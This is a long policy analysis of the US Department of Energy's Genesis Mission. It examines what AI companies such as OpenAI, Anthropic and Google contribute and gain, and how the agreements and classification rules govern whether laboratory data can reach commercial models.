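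Nvidia takes part in more of the work than any AI company is known to. By its own count, it is involved in more than 170 of the smaller projects and all 14 of the larger ones. As at Los Alamos, competing AI developers can buy the chips that benefit from what Nvidia learns.

### What four AI companies offer and get back

Among the four large developers, OpenAI is the most explicit about what it wants. When it signed its memorandum, the company wrote that its science programme depends on close contact with experts, access to scientific infrastructure and rigorous evaluation in real research settings. In return it offers its models, technical expertise and now the $200 million. OpenAI singles out fusion as a possible area of collaboration because the laboratories have fusion facilities, modelling tools and data, but it did not say which kind of fusion it meant. Laser fusion, which Livermore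 studies, involves some of the same physics as a thermonuclear weapon, whereas reactors that confine their fuel with magnets have much less to do with weapons. The laboratories could also bring data to a joint project without letting OpenAI train on them.

Anthropic offered Claude and a team of its engineers, who would build agents for the department, connect Claude to scientific instruments and write instructions for specialised tasks. Its priorities were energy, the life sciences and scientific productivity. The company also wrote that Claude could draw on fifty years of the department's research. It describes Claude using this research as context to suggest ideas and find patterns, which would not change the model's weights. In return, Anthropic expects to learn how scientists work with AI, and it plans to use that knowledge to develop the tools they use.

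Much of Anthropic's announcement describes what the company hopes to do. It "seeks" to provide these things and "aspires" to expand existing arrangements. The company is more definite that it had already introduced Claude at Livermore, which supports the podcast summary's mention of Anthropic's models there, and that it had worked with NNSA on a classifier that flags risky nuclear conversations.

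Google's offer looks most like an ordinary sale. In *How Google Public Sector and Google DeepMind can power the Genesis Mission*, Kelly and Douraghy (2025), who both work for Google, explain that the laboratories can buy Gemini for Government on the same terms and at the same prices as any other federal agency. More unusually, Google DeepMind gave all 17 laboratories early access to AI co-scientist, a system in which several AI agents work together on hypotheses, and planned to add other tools in 2026. Kelly and Douraghy do not mention any data, feedback or computing that Google would receive. Google may well get feedback anyway, since companies that give scientists early access to a research tool usually want to know what they think of it.

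xAI signed a memorandum and is still on the department's longer list, but it appears to have published nothing about the agreement. Neither what it promised nor how it benefits is public.

### One year in

The order requires the secretary of energy to report to the president within a year, and every year after that, on the platform's condition, measurable scientific advances, and the scope and results of partnerships with companies. The first report was due on 24 November 2026. The department published its fact sheet that day, but no annual report appears to have been published, and the order does not require the secretary to make one public. A candid public account of the partnerships would help to show what each company receives.

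The fact sheet leads with 297 projects at 369 institutions, the $2.5 billion in pledges and the mission's first supercomputer, Lux at Oak Ridge. These figures show that the programme is large and that the department built it quickly, but they are not the best measures of whether it improves anyone's models. Gil had proposed more useful measures to Congress in December 2025, including how well the AI models solve problems and whether scientists adopt them. In June 2026 he also said the mission should be judged partly on whether it creates frontier models tailored to science, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026).

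Funding for the rest of the department's science is disputed. At the December 2025 hearing, Deborah Ross, a Democratic member of the House Science Committee, complained that the administration had proposed cutting the department's Office of Science by 7% and had "fired world-class scientists". If AI companies value the laboratories' experts most, losing them would make the partnerships less valuable. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, a November 2026 interview with Zhang (2026), Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. Axios reported in *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that he has also asked Congress for more research money and a law to keep the mission going under later governments.

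Gil's most revealing comments came in the Nvidia post, published on 2 December 2026. The laboratories, he said, would adapt existing models with their own datasets and specialist knowledge instead of trying to build leading models independently. He estimated that about 75% of the tokens their scientists and engineers use would need to come from open models, to keep costs down. (A token is a small piece of text, often a word or part of one, and companies usually charge by the token.)

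If the laboratories follow that plan, much of their specialist data will go into copies of models that no single partner controls. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would supply the remaining quarter, perhaps for the hardest problems, and would still get feedback from scientists on those problems. But the 75% figure is a forecast about cost and doesn't measure what scientists use today. It appeared in a post by Nvidia, which releases open models and sells the chips they run on.

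## Three views of what the partners gain

People disagree about who benefits most from these partnerships. Some critics think a few companies are turning public data and expertise into a lasting private advantage. Officials who run the Genesis Mission agree that companies gain, but say everyone else will too. Scientists at Los Alamos describe their own laboratory as the one that needs help, which suggests that the government gets most of the benefit.

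The critics were mostly reacting to announcements made in 2025, Gil was speaking to Congress and to possible partners, and the Los Alamos staff were talking to a visiting reporter. Few of them were answering one another, so their arguments aren't always about the same question. Some are more about money or security than about whose models are better.

### A private advantage at public expense

Soon after the Department of Energy promoted the mission on X in November 2025, someone who posts as Teknium and works at Nous Research, a small American AI company, asked whether it was "just a subsidy for big labs", meaning large AI companies. VentureBeat's *What enterprises should know about the White House's new AI Manhattan Project* develops the complaint, arguing that the platform described in the executive order closely resembles what AI companies had been spending billions to build for themselves.

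OpenAI most obviously needed help. VentureBeat cites an estimate by The Register, a technology news site, that OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025 on revenue of $4.3 billion. Google trained Gemini 3 on its own chips in its own data centres, so it would have gained less from cheap government computing.

A week before the order, Senator Elizabeth Warren had already asked two White House officials in a letter whether the administration planned to prop up OpenAI and other AI companies with taxpayers' money, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025). Her letter was not about Genesis, but one of the officials, Michael Kratsios, has since promoted the mission as a way to pool federal scientific data and computing through partnerships with industry, as Scientific American reported.

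A subsidy alone would not give a company a lasting lead, because rivals can raise money elsewhere. Access to the platform is the more serious worry. VentureBeat points out that the order applies classification rules, export controls and user checks to the platform, and never mentions open-source models. Some people had expected a more open approach because JD Vance, now the vice president, had warned as a senator against regulations that protect established technology companies.

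If the critics are right, a company like Nous would help pay, through its taxes, for data that it cannot see and that improve its larger rivals' models. Those rivals would then attract more of the laboratories' scientists as users, learn more about their models' mistakes, and extend their lead. Temporary access could in this way become a permanent advantage, even if the government never paid the companies anything.

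Some press coverage treats companies' access as settled. Briefly's *Trump's AI 'Genesis Mission'* says the project gives technology companies "unprecedented access" to data and computing. VentureBeat is more careful, noting that the order does not guarantee companies access, offer them subsidised prices or set aside public money for training their models.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of large technology companies, published a more detailed objection, *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), two weeks before the order. The paper discusses OpenAI's agreement with the national laboratories alongside plans to use chatbots to draft reactor licences. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that such work requires giving OpenAI sensitive nuclear secrets, "either through model training or as inputs". The knowledge needed for nuclear power overlaps with the knowledge needed for weapons,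 and in their view AI companies lack the expertise to decide what is secret or to manage its misuse. They add that a model trained on such data will contain some representation of it, which an attacker may be able to extract.

Much of Guerra and Khlaaf's argument concerns the spread of nuclear weapons, and would hold even if OpenAI made no money from the data. But they also object to the concentration of power. AI companies are buying the output of nuclear plants, investing in new reactor designs and seeking access to nuclear data. One example Guerra and Khlaaf give is Oklo, a reactor start-up whose backers include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and which they say has access to the government's weapons-grade plutonium. They think this combination lets a few firms monopolise scarce energy, infrastructure and nuclear material that ought to serve the public.

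It is less clear that Guerra and Khlaaf, two of the sharpest critics of giving companies this data, expect it to produce better models. Microsoft wrote in a proposal for nuclear licensing that generative AI needs live, project-specific data as well as historical records. Guerra and Khlaaf treat this as a demand for nuclear secrets in return for improvements that have yet to appear, and they doubt that the data has helped the companies' models.

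Their objection also fits some arrangements better than others. They worry about companies controlling nuclear data through models in the companies' own clouds, but Venado belongs to the government, and o3 isn't trained on the questions scientists ask it. The difference between typing a secret into a prompt and training a model on it matters a great deal on a closed government network, but less on a company's computers, where the secret might leak either way.

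### A gain for everyone who joins

In December 2025, Democratic members of Congress Bill Foster of Illinois and April McClain Delaney of Maryland raised a version of the critics' worry with Gil. They urged him to make sure that the mission would not work with only a select group of companies. Gil agreed, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology.

The Department of Energy promises to open parts of the platform to qualified outsiders so that American science as a whole benefits. It can point to its long list of partners and to the executive order, which requires the secretary of energy to structure partnerships so that they "maximize public benefit". *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026), a department slide presentation, also describes the consortium as a single point of access to its members and their resources.

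Gil told Power Magazine that he asks federal agencies, states, companies, universities and philanthropies whether they believe this computing revolution will transform science. If they do, he asks them to invest alongside the department and contribute whatever they are good at. On this view, a partner's benefits are a return on what it contributes, and a company that stays out is mostly responsible for missing them.

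Several of Gil's favourite examples are gains that no AI company could easily keep to itself. Brookhaven is building a model called Grid FM that calculates how power flows through an electrical grid about 100 times faster than existing methods. Planning an expansion of the Texas grid could require some 10 billion such calculations, which would take 20 years with existing methods. Gil expects Grid FM to finish them in two months, and Texans would benefit from a better grid whether or not the work improved GPT or Gemini. In fusion, researchers train AI models on the output of slow, trusted simulations, and these models then make predictions thousands of times faster.

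Gil also addressed the fear that companies will take secrets. He told Congress that "models represent data", so the department will restrict access to a model according to the data used to train it. It may share a model trained only on public science, but it will not let private companies take one that contains classified information. He said Genesis would use several specialised models instead of one all-purpose model, partly to stop sensitive material spreading from one field to another.

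Anthropic worked with NNSA on a classifier that flags risky nuclear conversations. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* promises to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that any AI developer can build something similar. Companies have little reason to keep a safety tool to themselves, though, since they all suffer if a competitor's chatbot helps somebody build a bomb. It would be more surprising if a company shared data that made its model better at chemistry.

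The case for a shared gain depends heavily on promises. "Qualified" could describe thousands of organisations or a few dozen. "Public benefit" is a looser test than equal access, because the department could decide that the public gains most when one company has exclusive rights to a discovery and so a reason to turn it into a product. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that Gil said "everybody's invited, everybody can participate" in February 2026, but he said it in an answer about winning over people who fear AI, not about who may use which dataset.

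That same month, more than 400 people from universities and science philanthropies met in Virginia to discuss working with the mission. According to the Department of Energy's *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026), they repeatedly described negotiations over intellectual property and data sharing as among the hardest and slowest parts of any partnership. They also mentioned a "human instinct to protect hard-earned data". They asked for standard contracts and open datasets, and praised the Human Genome Project for making its data widely available. One joint project they suggested was digitising historical nuclear data.

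If universities with legal departments find the paperwork difficult, a ten-person start-up will find it harder. Companies with many lawyers could therefore gain access first, even if the platform is open to everyone in principle. How much that matters depends on how long their head start lasts.

### A bargain for the government

Aric Hagberg, however, has admitted that Los Alamos is not leading in AI. If the companies are ahead, the laboratories have more to gain from them than to offer in return. According to Vox, the government used to direct research into technology for its own needs, and companies found commercial uses later, as they did with the internet. With AI, companies develop products for ordinary customers, and the weapons laboratories try to catch up.

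Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the Los Alamos National Security AI Office, similarly told Vox that only a handful of people knew enough to understand what was happening in the early days of nuclear energy. With AI, he said, "everybody knows what's going on", and much of the work is open source. If he is right, the laboratories may have no secret knowledge about AI to offer their partners.

By analogy with IBM's role in the Manhattan Project, OpenAI is selling Los Alamos a better calculator. At Los Alamos, the physicists Nicholas Metropolis and Richard Feynman raced IBM punch-card machines against a team of people with desk calculators. The people kept up for two days, then tired and fell behind. The machines gave the laboratory its calculations sooner. IBM may have learned something about what physicists need from a calculating machine, but it had little commercial use for the physics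 of bombs.

The visible flow of resources fits this account. Companies have pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the mission. Broadband Breakfast reports that the faster research Gil hopes for will require the large AI supercomputers of Silicon Valley's biggest companies. The pattern extends well beyond weapons. In the White House's July 2026 announcement, Scott Hutchins, chief scientist at the Department of Agriculture, spoke of partners who "help us to solve agricultural challenges" with plant data his department already collects.

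When Los Alamos National Laboratory announced its agreement with OpenAI, it listed only benefits to the country that the models might help bring about, including new treatments for disease, better detection of biological and cyber threats, and a safer power grid. OpenAI's announcement used several of the same phrases. These announcements aren't strong evidence about what OpenAI gains, since a company announcing a deal with a weapons laboratory to an audience of politicians would be unlikely to lead with what it hoped to get out of it.

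On this account, the companies gain mostly sales and a better reputation. OpenAI put the number of scientists at the national laboratories at about 15,000, far below the 40,000 that Gil's department usually gives, but still a desirable group of customers. Gary Grider was surprised by how fast his colleagues came to depend on the system. Such dependence can be worth a lot to a supplier when a contract comes up for renewal, but it doesn't make the supplier's model better at physics.

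Hagberg and Fairchild were talking about who leads in AI, and nobody at Los Alamos has claimed that OpenAI learns nothing from the laboratory. A laboratory can be behind in AI and still know more than anyone else about plutonium, so their remarks are compatible with a company gaining a great deal from the laboratory's scientists. The remarks mainly undermine the idea that the companies needed government help to build good models.

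The government's gains are also hard to measure. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from a think tank that supports the mission's ambitions, notes that Genesis started with 26 goals, while the Manhattan Project had one. IFP wants the department to set more concrete, numerical goals so that Congress can fund the work and check the results. Without such goals, it is hard to refute either officials who call the partnerships a bargain or critics who call them a giveaway.

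### Where they agree

Gil, his critics and the Los Alamos staff disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. They could all accept that the laboratories have data and instruments that companies lack, and that the companies have better general AI than the laboratories could build alone. They also seem to agree that the rules on access matter more than the number of companies that sign. Guerra and Khlaaf want much stronger safeguards on nuclear data, VentureBeat says the effect on AI companies depends on how the government structures access, and Gil promises to restrict models as strictly as the data inside them.

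The only example any of them gives of an AI company's model that got better at science because of national laboratory data is AlphaFold, which DeepMind trained on public data. They are mostly arguing about what will happen, or what might be happening out of public view.

More than one of these views could be right. A company might gain nothing from plutonium measurements that never leave Los Alamos, but quite a lot from a virologist who regularly points out its model's errors. The government could benefit greatly from both arrangements.

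### Five questions that divide them

1. **Can laboratory data reach the models that companies sell?** If they can, and only a few companies receive them, the critics have a strong case. If they reach anyone who is qualified, Gil is closer to the truth. If they stay inside the laboratories, the government keeps most of what they are worth. Gil's rule about treating models like data should keep classified material in, but he also told Power Magazine that the mission's new supercomputers will customise companies' leading models for science. He did not say there who would keep the customised copies.

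2. **Would the data make those models better?** A company could receive a huge archive and find that its model had already learned most of the relevant science from published papers. In that case the laboratories' secrets would still need protecting, but they would not give anyone a better product, and the government would be the main winner. If the data do bring a large improvement, then everything depends on who else can get them. Here the critics disagree among themselves. Guerra and Khlaaf doubt that specialist data can fix the faults they care about, and cite NASA researchers who rejected fine-tuning as a remedy when language models write safety arguments for critical systems.

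3. **What is the scientists' feedback worth?** Scientists can give it without handing over secret data, as Anthropic and NNSA found. In Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the company explains that NNSA had to keep some information classified, so the two sides tested their classifier on artificial conversations based on NNSA's examples. If only laboratory scientists can give such help, and they give it privately to the company whose model they use, the critics are right to expect a private advantage. If companies pool what they learn, the gain is shared. And if a company can hire equally good experts elsewhere, the laboratories are giving it little that it couldn't buy.

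4. **Does the government's computing power matter?** Teknium's complaint about a subsidy depends mostly on this. It would be justified if AI companies trained their own commercial models on public supercomputers for less than the market price. If the machines mainly serve scientists, and outsiders can apply to use them, the benefit is shared. If the companies already have far more computing power than the government and are giving some of it away, the subsidy runs in the other direction.

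5. **Do competitors without access keep up?** This may be the easiest question to investigate, because nobody needs to see inside a classified network to compare the models that come out. If partners pull ahead of everyone else and stay there, that supports the critics. If outsiders catch up once the department opens its data and tools, that supports Gil. If no gap ever appears, the partners probably gained little beyond sales and reputation. But the gap would have to appear in fields where the laboratories have something special to offer, such as the physics of materials under extreme pressure. A company that falls behind in everything, including writing code and essays, is more likely to be short of money or chips.

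## Can laboratory data end up in a company's models?

Unclassified laboratory data can end up in a company's models. Under standard agreements that the Department of Energy published in July 2026, a company may own and sell a model fine-tuned on a national laboratory's data. A company cannot legally do the same with nuclear secrets, because the department treats a model trained on secrets as a secret too.

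There is no publicly known case of a partner's general model, such as GPT or Claude, being trained on laboratory data that competitors could not get. This is limited evidence that it hasn't happened, because the agreements are only a few months old and AI companies seldom disclose what they train on.

Laboratory data could reach a company's model in several ways. The company might train on data that the government has released, or collect the questions scientists type and the answers they get. A laboratory might fine-tune the company's model and return the weights, or the two might build a new model together. People who have seen the data could also use what they remember when they work on the company's models.

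### Nuclear secrets

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Restricted Data is secret from the moment somebody creates it, even if nobody marks it as secret. It stays secret until the government decides that publishing it would pose no undue risk to the country's defence. Anyone who passes it on intending to harm the United States can go to prison for life.

Converting Restricted Data into another form doesn't remove the restrictions on it. Under the rule Gil described to Congress, weights trained on Restricted Data stay as restricted as the data, and the same goes for a model's answers. A paragraph about warhead design can be Restricted Data even if a chatbot wrote it and no document contains it.

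Testing can show that a fine-tuned model reveals a secret, but a laboratory can't rule out that some untested question would draw one out. An official who approved the model's release would be taking a large risk for the company's benefit.

Even feedback on a model's answers is difficult, because it can confirm classified information. The department tells people with clearances not to comment on classified information that has appeared in public. If a chatbot's answer about a warhead happens to be right, a weapons scientist who marks it as correct has confirmed a secret, so the rating could be as sensitive as a classified document. At Los Alamos, where o3 runs on an isolated network, this probably rules out much of the most weapons-specific feedback.

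Declassification is the legal way for classified data to leave a laboratory, but it gives a partner little advantage. Once the department has declassified and published a measurement, every AI company can train on it. A partner could gain more from a result that the department declassifies but keeps off the internet, for instance because export rules apply to it.

### Released data, and data that companies help to clean

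Companies can already train on whatever the laboratories publish, as DeepMind did with the Protein Data Bank. Section 50404 of the 2025 budget law should increase the supply. It requires the secretary of energy to get the laboratories to work with American industry on the department's scientific data, so that the data is "structured, cleaned, and preprocessed" for AI, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404*, 2025). eCALS's *DOE releases request for information on transformational AI models* reported that the department responded by planning a public-private consortium to prepare the data and build models with it.

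The law requires the department to provide the models to the scientific community through the American Science Cloud, but it does not require this for the cleaned data. It permits the use of that data in developing microelectronics and sets no deadline for giving it to anyone outside the partnership. A company that helps to clean a data set could therefore work with it well before its competitors.

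"Provide" is also vague. The department could satisfy it by letting scientists query a model in the cloud, without letting anyone download the weights. A competing developer would learn much less from querying the model than from the data.

### The agreements the department has issued

Section 5(c) of Executive Order 14363, which launched the Genesis Mission, requires the secretary of energy to write standard data-use and model-sharing agreements. The secretary must also settle who owns, licenses and commercialises the results, including inventions from AI-run experiments, and must vet outside users and hold them to uniform access rules. Unlike the mission's other early tasks, these have no deadline. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that the department turns away could not sue under it.

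The Department of Energy published the templates about seven months later, in *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), as part of the mission's March 2026 funding competition. They do not cover OpenAI's deployment at Los Alamos, and future projects under the companies' memoranda may use different terms. The department expects teams to negotiate, so signed versions could differ. The templates are still the best public guide to what the department is willing to give a company.

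A winning team signs a flexible contract with the department called an "other transaction agreement", which is neither a purchase nor a grant. If the team includes a national laboratory, the company and the laboratory also sign a bridge agreement, under which they exchange no money. Bridge agreements have an open version and a proprietary version, and a company's advantage depends heavily on which one it signs.

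Under the open version, both sides put everything they generate, including cleaned data, code and model weights, under an open-source licence and intend to publish it once it is finished. Neither may bring in information it considers proprietary. A company that guards its weights would probably not offer its best model on those terms, but it could contribute a smaller one, and its competitors could download the result.

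The proprietary version comes with a data use agreement, which offers three ways to divide up a fine-tuned model:

- whoever develops the weights owns them, subject to the licence on the original model
- the company and the laboratory own the weights jointly
- the laboratory owns the architecture and training code, and the company owns the weights for the particular task

An AI company would probably prefer the first if its own engineers do the training. The third seems better suited to a scientific model that the partners build from scratch than to a model like GPT, since the company would hardly sign over an architecture it already owned.

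The partners also choose who may deploy the model. If they choose the company, it gets a permanent licence to copy, adapt and distribute the project's data and models for the purpose of deploying the model in the United States. The department and the laboratory keep a licence too, but for two years after the project ends they may share unpublished material only within the government and with their own contractors. If the partners choose the laboratory, the company can keep using the results but cannot distribute them. In both cases, either side can mark what it produces as protected for five years.

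Data that a laboratory owned before the project count as "background", and the company may use them only to carry out the project. It needs a separate licence to use them afterwards. So a company could be free to sell weights trained on the laboratory's archive but have no right to train its next model on that archive. The weights matter more than the archive for most commercial purposes, although a company that wants to retrain every few months would be worse off without the data.

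The template requires both sides to record where the project's training data came from and to keep detailed logs, but those records cover only the project's model. They wouldn't show whether engineers at the company's headquarters had used the laboratory's data in another model without permission. To prevent that, the laboratory would have to rely largely on trust and the threat of a lawsuit.

The terms are stricter for dangerous subjects. Partners must run safety tests before they release a model or data set that could help someone design a pathogen or a chemical weapon, and they may restrict access to it or withhold it. This should keep some weapons-adjacent models off the open market, but it does less to stop the company that built one from learning from it.

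The same funding competition has changed the laboratories' contracts. The *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026) for Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, has a July 2026 clause that lets companies working under the laboratory protect "Curated Data and Model Data" for up to five years. Brookhaven National Laboratory has added the same clause. Much of the department's material is unusable until someone cleans it, so five years of exclusive use of a cleaned copy could give a company a real head start, even if the raw files are open to everyone.

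Foreign competitors face a further barrier. For two years after a project ends, companies need the department's permission to share unpublished results with organisations under foreign control. They may still release the results publicly under an open licence.

It does not appear to be public which of the mission's 297 projects chose proprietary terms, or whether any of them fine-tunes a model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI.

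### What a CRADA adds

Bridge agreements rest on the same law as the CRADA, which companies and federal laboratories have used since the 1980s. Under a CRADA, a company can choose an exclusive licence to any invention that the laboratory's employees make during the project, at a reasonable price and within a field of use agreed beforehand. It can also keep results confidential for up to five years.

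This confidentiality is unusual because research by a federal laboratory would often be open to anyone who requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. NETL's *Short Form CRADA* (2026), a model contract from the National Energy Technology Laboratory, lets either side protect new results that would have counted as a trade secret or confidential business information if a private company had produced them. A company can therefore temporarily keep a government scientist's measurements secret.

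A CRADA helps an AI company keep its model weights secret, which is probably worth more to the company than the licence. Companies can patent a new alloy or a method of making one, but they usually can't patent a model's weights, so they protect them by keeping them secret.

Weapons-adjacent work could stay private for much longer than the five years that apply to an ordinary cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). The Department of Energy's August order, *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (2026), allows export-controlled information from a CRADA to be withheld from the public for up to 30 years, partly to preserve its commercial value. Many simulations of explosions, reactors or materials under extreme pressure could fall under export controls without being classified. A partner that helped produce them might keep its lead long after five years.

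The order also makes agreements easier to sign. A laboratory's operator can approve a low-risk CRADA itself if the project fits a scope of work the department has already accepted. Classified projects need specific approval from a security official.

### The chipmakers' bargain

In 1997 Intel, AMD and Motorola tried to turn weapons laboratories' expertise into a commercial lead. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and shorter wavelengths allow finer circuits. The three companies wanted to use extreme ultraviolet light. Air and ordinary lenses absorb it, so the machine would need a vacuum and extremely smooth mirrors. Livermore, Sandia and Berkeley had spent years on such optics, partly for fusion and weapons research.

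The companies formed a joint venture, EUV LLC, and agreed to spend about $250 million over three years on a CRADA with the three laboratories. In return, the venture got rights to the technology for making chips, and its members were to have priority access to the machines. More chipmakers joined later. By 2001 the laboratories had a working prototype.

But none of the chipmakers built lithography machines, so another company had to turn the prototype into a product. The leading manufacturers were foreign. The US government kept out Japan's Nikon and in 1999 admitted ASML, a Dutch company, which promised to do research and buy parts in the United States. An American manufacturer, Silicon Valley Group, also took part, and ASML bought it in 2001.

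ASML then spent most of two decades and much more money making the machines reliable enough for a factory. It is now the only company that sells them. Samsung and TSMC, neither a founder of the venture, were mass-producing chips with the technology by 2019. Intel, which had led the effort, followed in 2023. By then AMD had sold its factories and was buying chips from TSMC, and Motorola had left the chip business.

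ASML profited most, and the founders' early rights had little value by the time there was anything to buy. Critics of the Genesis Mission could fairly cite this as public expertise enriching one company. It also shows that paying for access to a national laboratory does not guarantee a lead, since ASML won by finishing the engineering when nobody else did.

The comparison fails because AI models reach the market much faster. A lithography machine took about 20 years to reach the factory, so a few years of exclusivity gave almost no advantage. A company can start selling a fine-tuned model within weeks, and most models are obsolete within two years, so five years of confidentiality could cover a model's entire commercial life.

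### Prompts and answers

When scientists use a chatbot that runs on the company's own computers, their questions often include unpublished results, and the company could use their corrections to train its models.

White House memorandum M-25-22 of April 2025 tells agencies to write contracts that stop vendors from training or fine-tuning models on government data without the agency's explicit consent, according to National Law Review. The rule covers non-public data. The memorandum is mainly about buying AI cheaply and avoiding dependence on one vendor, judging by the summary in AGORA's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025). JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* cautions that the government would have to change its purchasing regulations before instructions like the one on training data could bind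 companies.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can use, has started to do that. Its new contract clause went through several drafts in 2026. An early version would have given the government any model that a contractor fine-tuned on government data, leaving the contractor only its base model, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*. The June draft defined government data to include both what officials submit to a model and what it generates for them, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. PubKGroup reported that the draft banned contractors from using those data for training or commercial purposes.

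The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a deviation from its existing regulations so that it could use the clause before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes changes to the clause but does not mention dropping the ban on training, so the ban has probably survived. The clause also overrides a vendor's ordinary terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This matters because a scientist may click "accept" on terms that nobody at the laboratory has read.

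One addition covers what a company can infer without reading the conversations. The clause defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used a model and that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its non-public activities. A sudden rise in questions about one isotope would be an example. But the definition of a model's outputs excludes technical information that the system itself generates, so a company may still be able to keep some records of errors and response times.

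These rules fit the laboratories' arrangements badly. Both the memorandum and the clause concern purchases, but much of the AI in the Genesis Mission is not purchased. An industry executive told ExecutiveGov that companies are contributing to the mission in the hope of later revenue rather than being paid for services. The other transaction agreements are explicitly not procurements. Contractors run nearly all of the national laboratories and buy much of their own software, so a laboratory may not use a GSA contract even when it pays. M-25-22 also exempts national security systems, which probably include the classified network at Los Alamos.

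The Department of Energy's data use agreement covers part of the gap. Project partners may use only approved cloud services that prevent the provider from keeping data or using it for training. Nobody may put protected or sensitive data into a generative AI service unless the data's owner agrees and training is switched off.

The weakness in all these rules is that an agency can consent to a company training on its data, and it might do so in return for free access or a better model. No laboratory is known to have agreed to this, and Sandia chose not to allow it when it set up its own copy of ChatGPT.

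### What people remember

A Livermore physicist who takes a job at an AI company is legally required to protect Restricted Data for life, and so is a company engineer who got a clearance to help install a model. The engineer's clearance does not let the company use that data.

General skill is different because much of it is neither classified nor written down. The physicist may know which numerical methods fail near a shock wave, or how to tell a careful simulation from a sloppy one, and can teach this to colleagues, who can turn it into training examples. Any AI company can hire such people, although one with a laboratory partnership meets more of them.

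Partnerships also let this kind of knowledge pass without anyone changing jobs. OpenAI's memorandum with the department provides for an exchange of technical expertise. The company had already held an event where more than 1,000 scientists from nine national laboratories tried its models on problems from their own fields and, according to OpenAI, gave "structured feedback to inform future system development". OpenAI has thus openly stated that it wants the scientists' knowledge to influence its later models, but it has not described any particular change that resulted.

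The nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with NNSA is the best-documented case of secret expertise influencing a company's product, though recognising dangerous conversations is different from making Claude better at nuclear physics. An agency could help with ordinary science in the same way if it were willing to spend its experts' time turning secret knowledge into advice it could safely share.

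### Two data sets from one laboratory

Suppose Livermore has two datasets on how metals behave under shock. One contains measurements of plutonium from classified experiments, and the other contains 40,000 unclassified simulations of copper and tantalum. An AI company wants to train its model on both.

The company wins a Genesis award in January 2027, but the award does not give it access to the plutonium measurements. The Department of Energy's template is for unclassified research that the partners can release to the public, and it rules out access to classified information. Under a separate arrangement, and with the company's permission, Livermore could load the model onto a classified computer and fine-tune it there on the measurements. The laboratory's physicists would then have a model that could answer questions about plutonium, and the department would treat the new weights as classified.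 The company could not take those weights back or train on answers that revealed the measurements.

If a classification officer later decides that one number, such as a melting temperature at moderate pressure, is safe to publish, the company and its competitors can all train their next models on it. A cleared engineer might also tell colleagues that the model makes mistakes with units, if a reviewer agrees that this reveals nothing sensitive. The company would then fix a general fault without adding any information about plutonium to the model.

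The copper and tantalum archive is much more likely to be released. Livermore first checks whether export rules apply, and whether thousands of individually harmless simulations become sensitive when combined. Tantalum is dense and strong, so a reviewer might ask why the laboratory ran so many. If the archive passes, Livermore could publish it, and the company would then gain no advantage over its competitors.

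Instead, the partners sign the proprietary agreement and agree that whoever develops the weights will own them and that the company may deploy the model. The company's engineers fine-tune a copy of its general model on the archive, and the project ends in December 2028. The company owns the new weights and can sell the model to American engineering firms, but it has to delete the archive unless it negotiates another licence.

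Whether the company's main chatbot also improves depends on how the partners fill in the template's blank space for describing the "project models". If they write "a model of metals under shock", the company's licence covers that model, and using the project's data to train the chatbot would be hard to justify. A broader description might allow it. The company could also try training the chatbot on thousands of worked problems generated by the metals model. Under the template, such synthetic data is a product of the project, so the same limits should apply, but Livermore would find this use of it very hard to detect.

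The partners might also produce unexpected information about nuclear materials during the project. The company would then have to send it to the department by registered mail for a classification review and restrict access while it waited. If the department did not answer within 90 days of receiving the information, the company could lift the restriction.

Livermore may not give the weights to the company's competitors before January 2031. From then on it apparently could, even though the five-year protection on some of the material would still be running. The template doesn't require it to, however, and by then the company will probably have replaced the model several times.

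## Does specialist data make models better at weapons-adjacent science?

Livermore's copper and tantalum simulations are worth negotiating over only if they would improve the company's model. Specialist data can greatly improve a model that has not been trained on any. But Los Alamos and Nvidia found a more limited benefit in the clearest published test in a weapons-adjacent field. Extra training on fusion research raised a mid-sized model's score by about 11 percentage points, but the model still scored below the best general models. No published study appears to have measured how much a national laboratory's secret or unpublished data would improve a model like GPT or Claude.

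This question needs separate answers for general language models and scientific foundation models. GPT learns mainly from text, so it learns virology largely from papers and textbooks. A scientific foundation model learns from data such as amino acid sequences or the positions of atoms, so more papers would not improve it.

According to a Department of Energy fact sheet, the Genesis Mission plans to run its agents on the best reasoning models from US companies and to train specialist models on data from the department's simulations and experiments. An agent could then get a number from a specialist model, much as a person uses a calculator, without any change to the company's general model.

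### AlphaFold

Measuring the shape of one protein can take months of laboratory work. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the protein's sequence of amino acids. It learned to do this from the Protein Data Bank, which *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) describes as the largest open collection of such measurements. Each entry pairs a protein's sequence with its measured shape, which gave AlphaFold correct answers to learn from.

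Without publicly funded data on protein structures, DeepMind would have had very little to train AlphaFold on, so AlphaFold is good evidence that such data can make a new kind of model possible. But rivals had the same data, so AlphaFold does little to show that a company needs special access.

Those rivals followed quickly. The Chinese internet company Baidu built a similar model called HelixFold. In *Data Deficits*, the blogger alexwasburne calls it a knock-off and complains that Chinese organisations had done little to build the databank.

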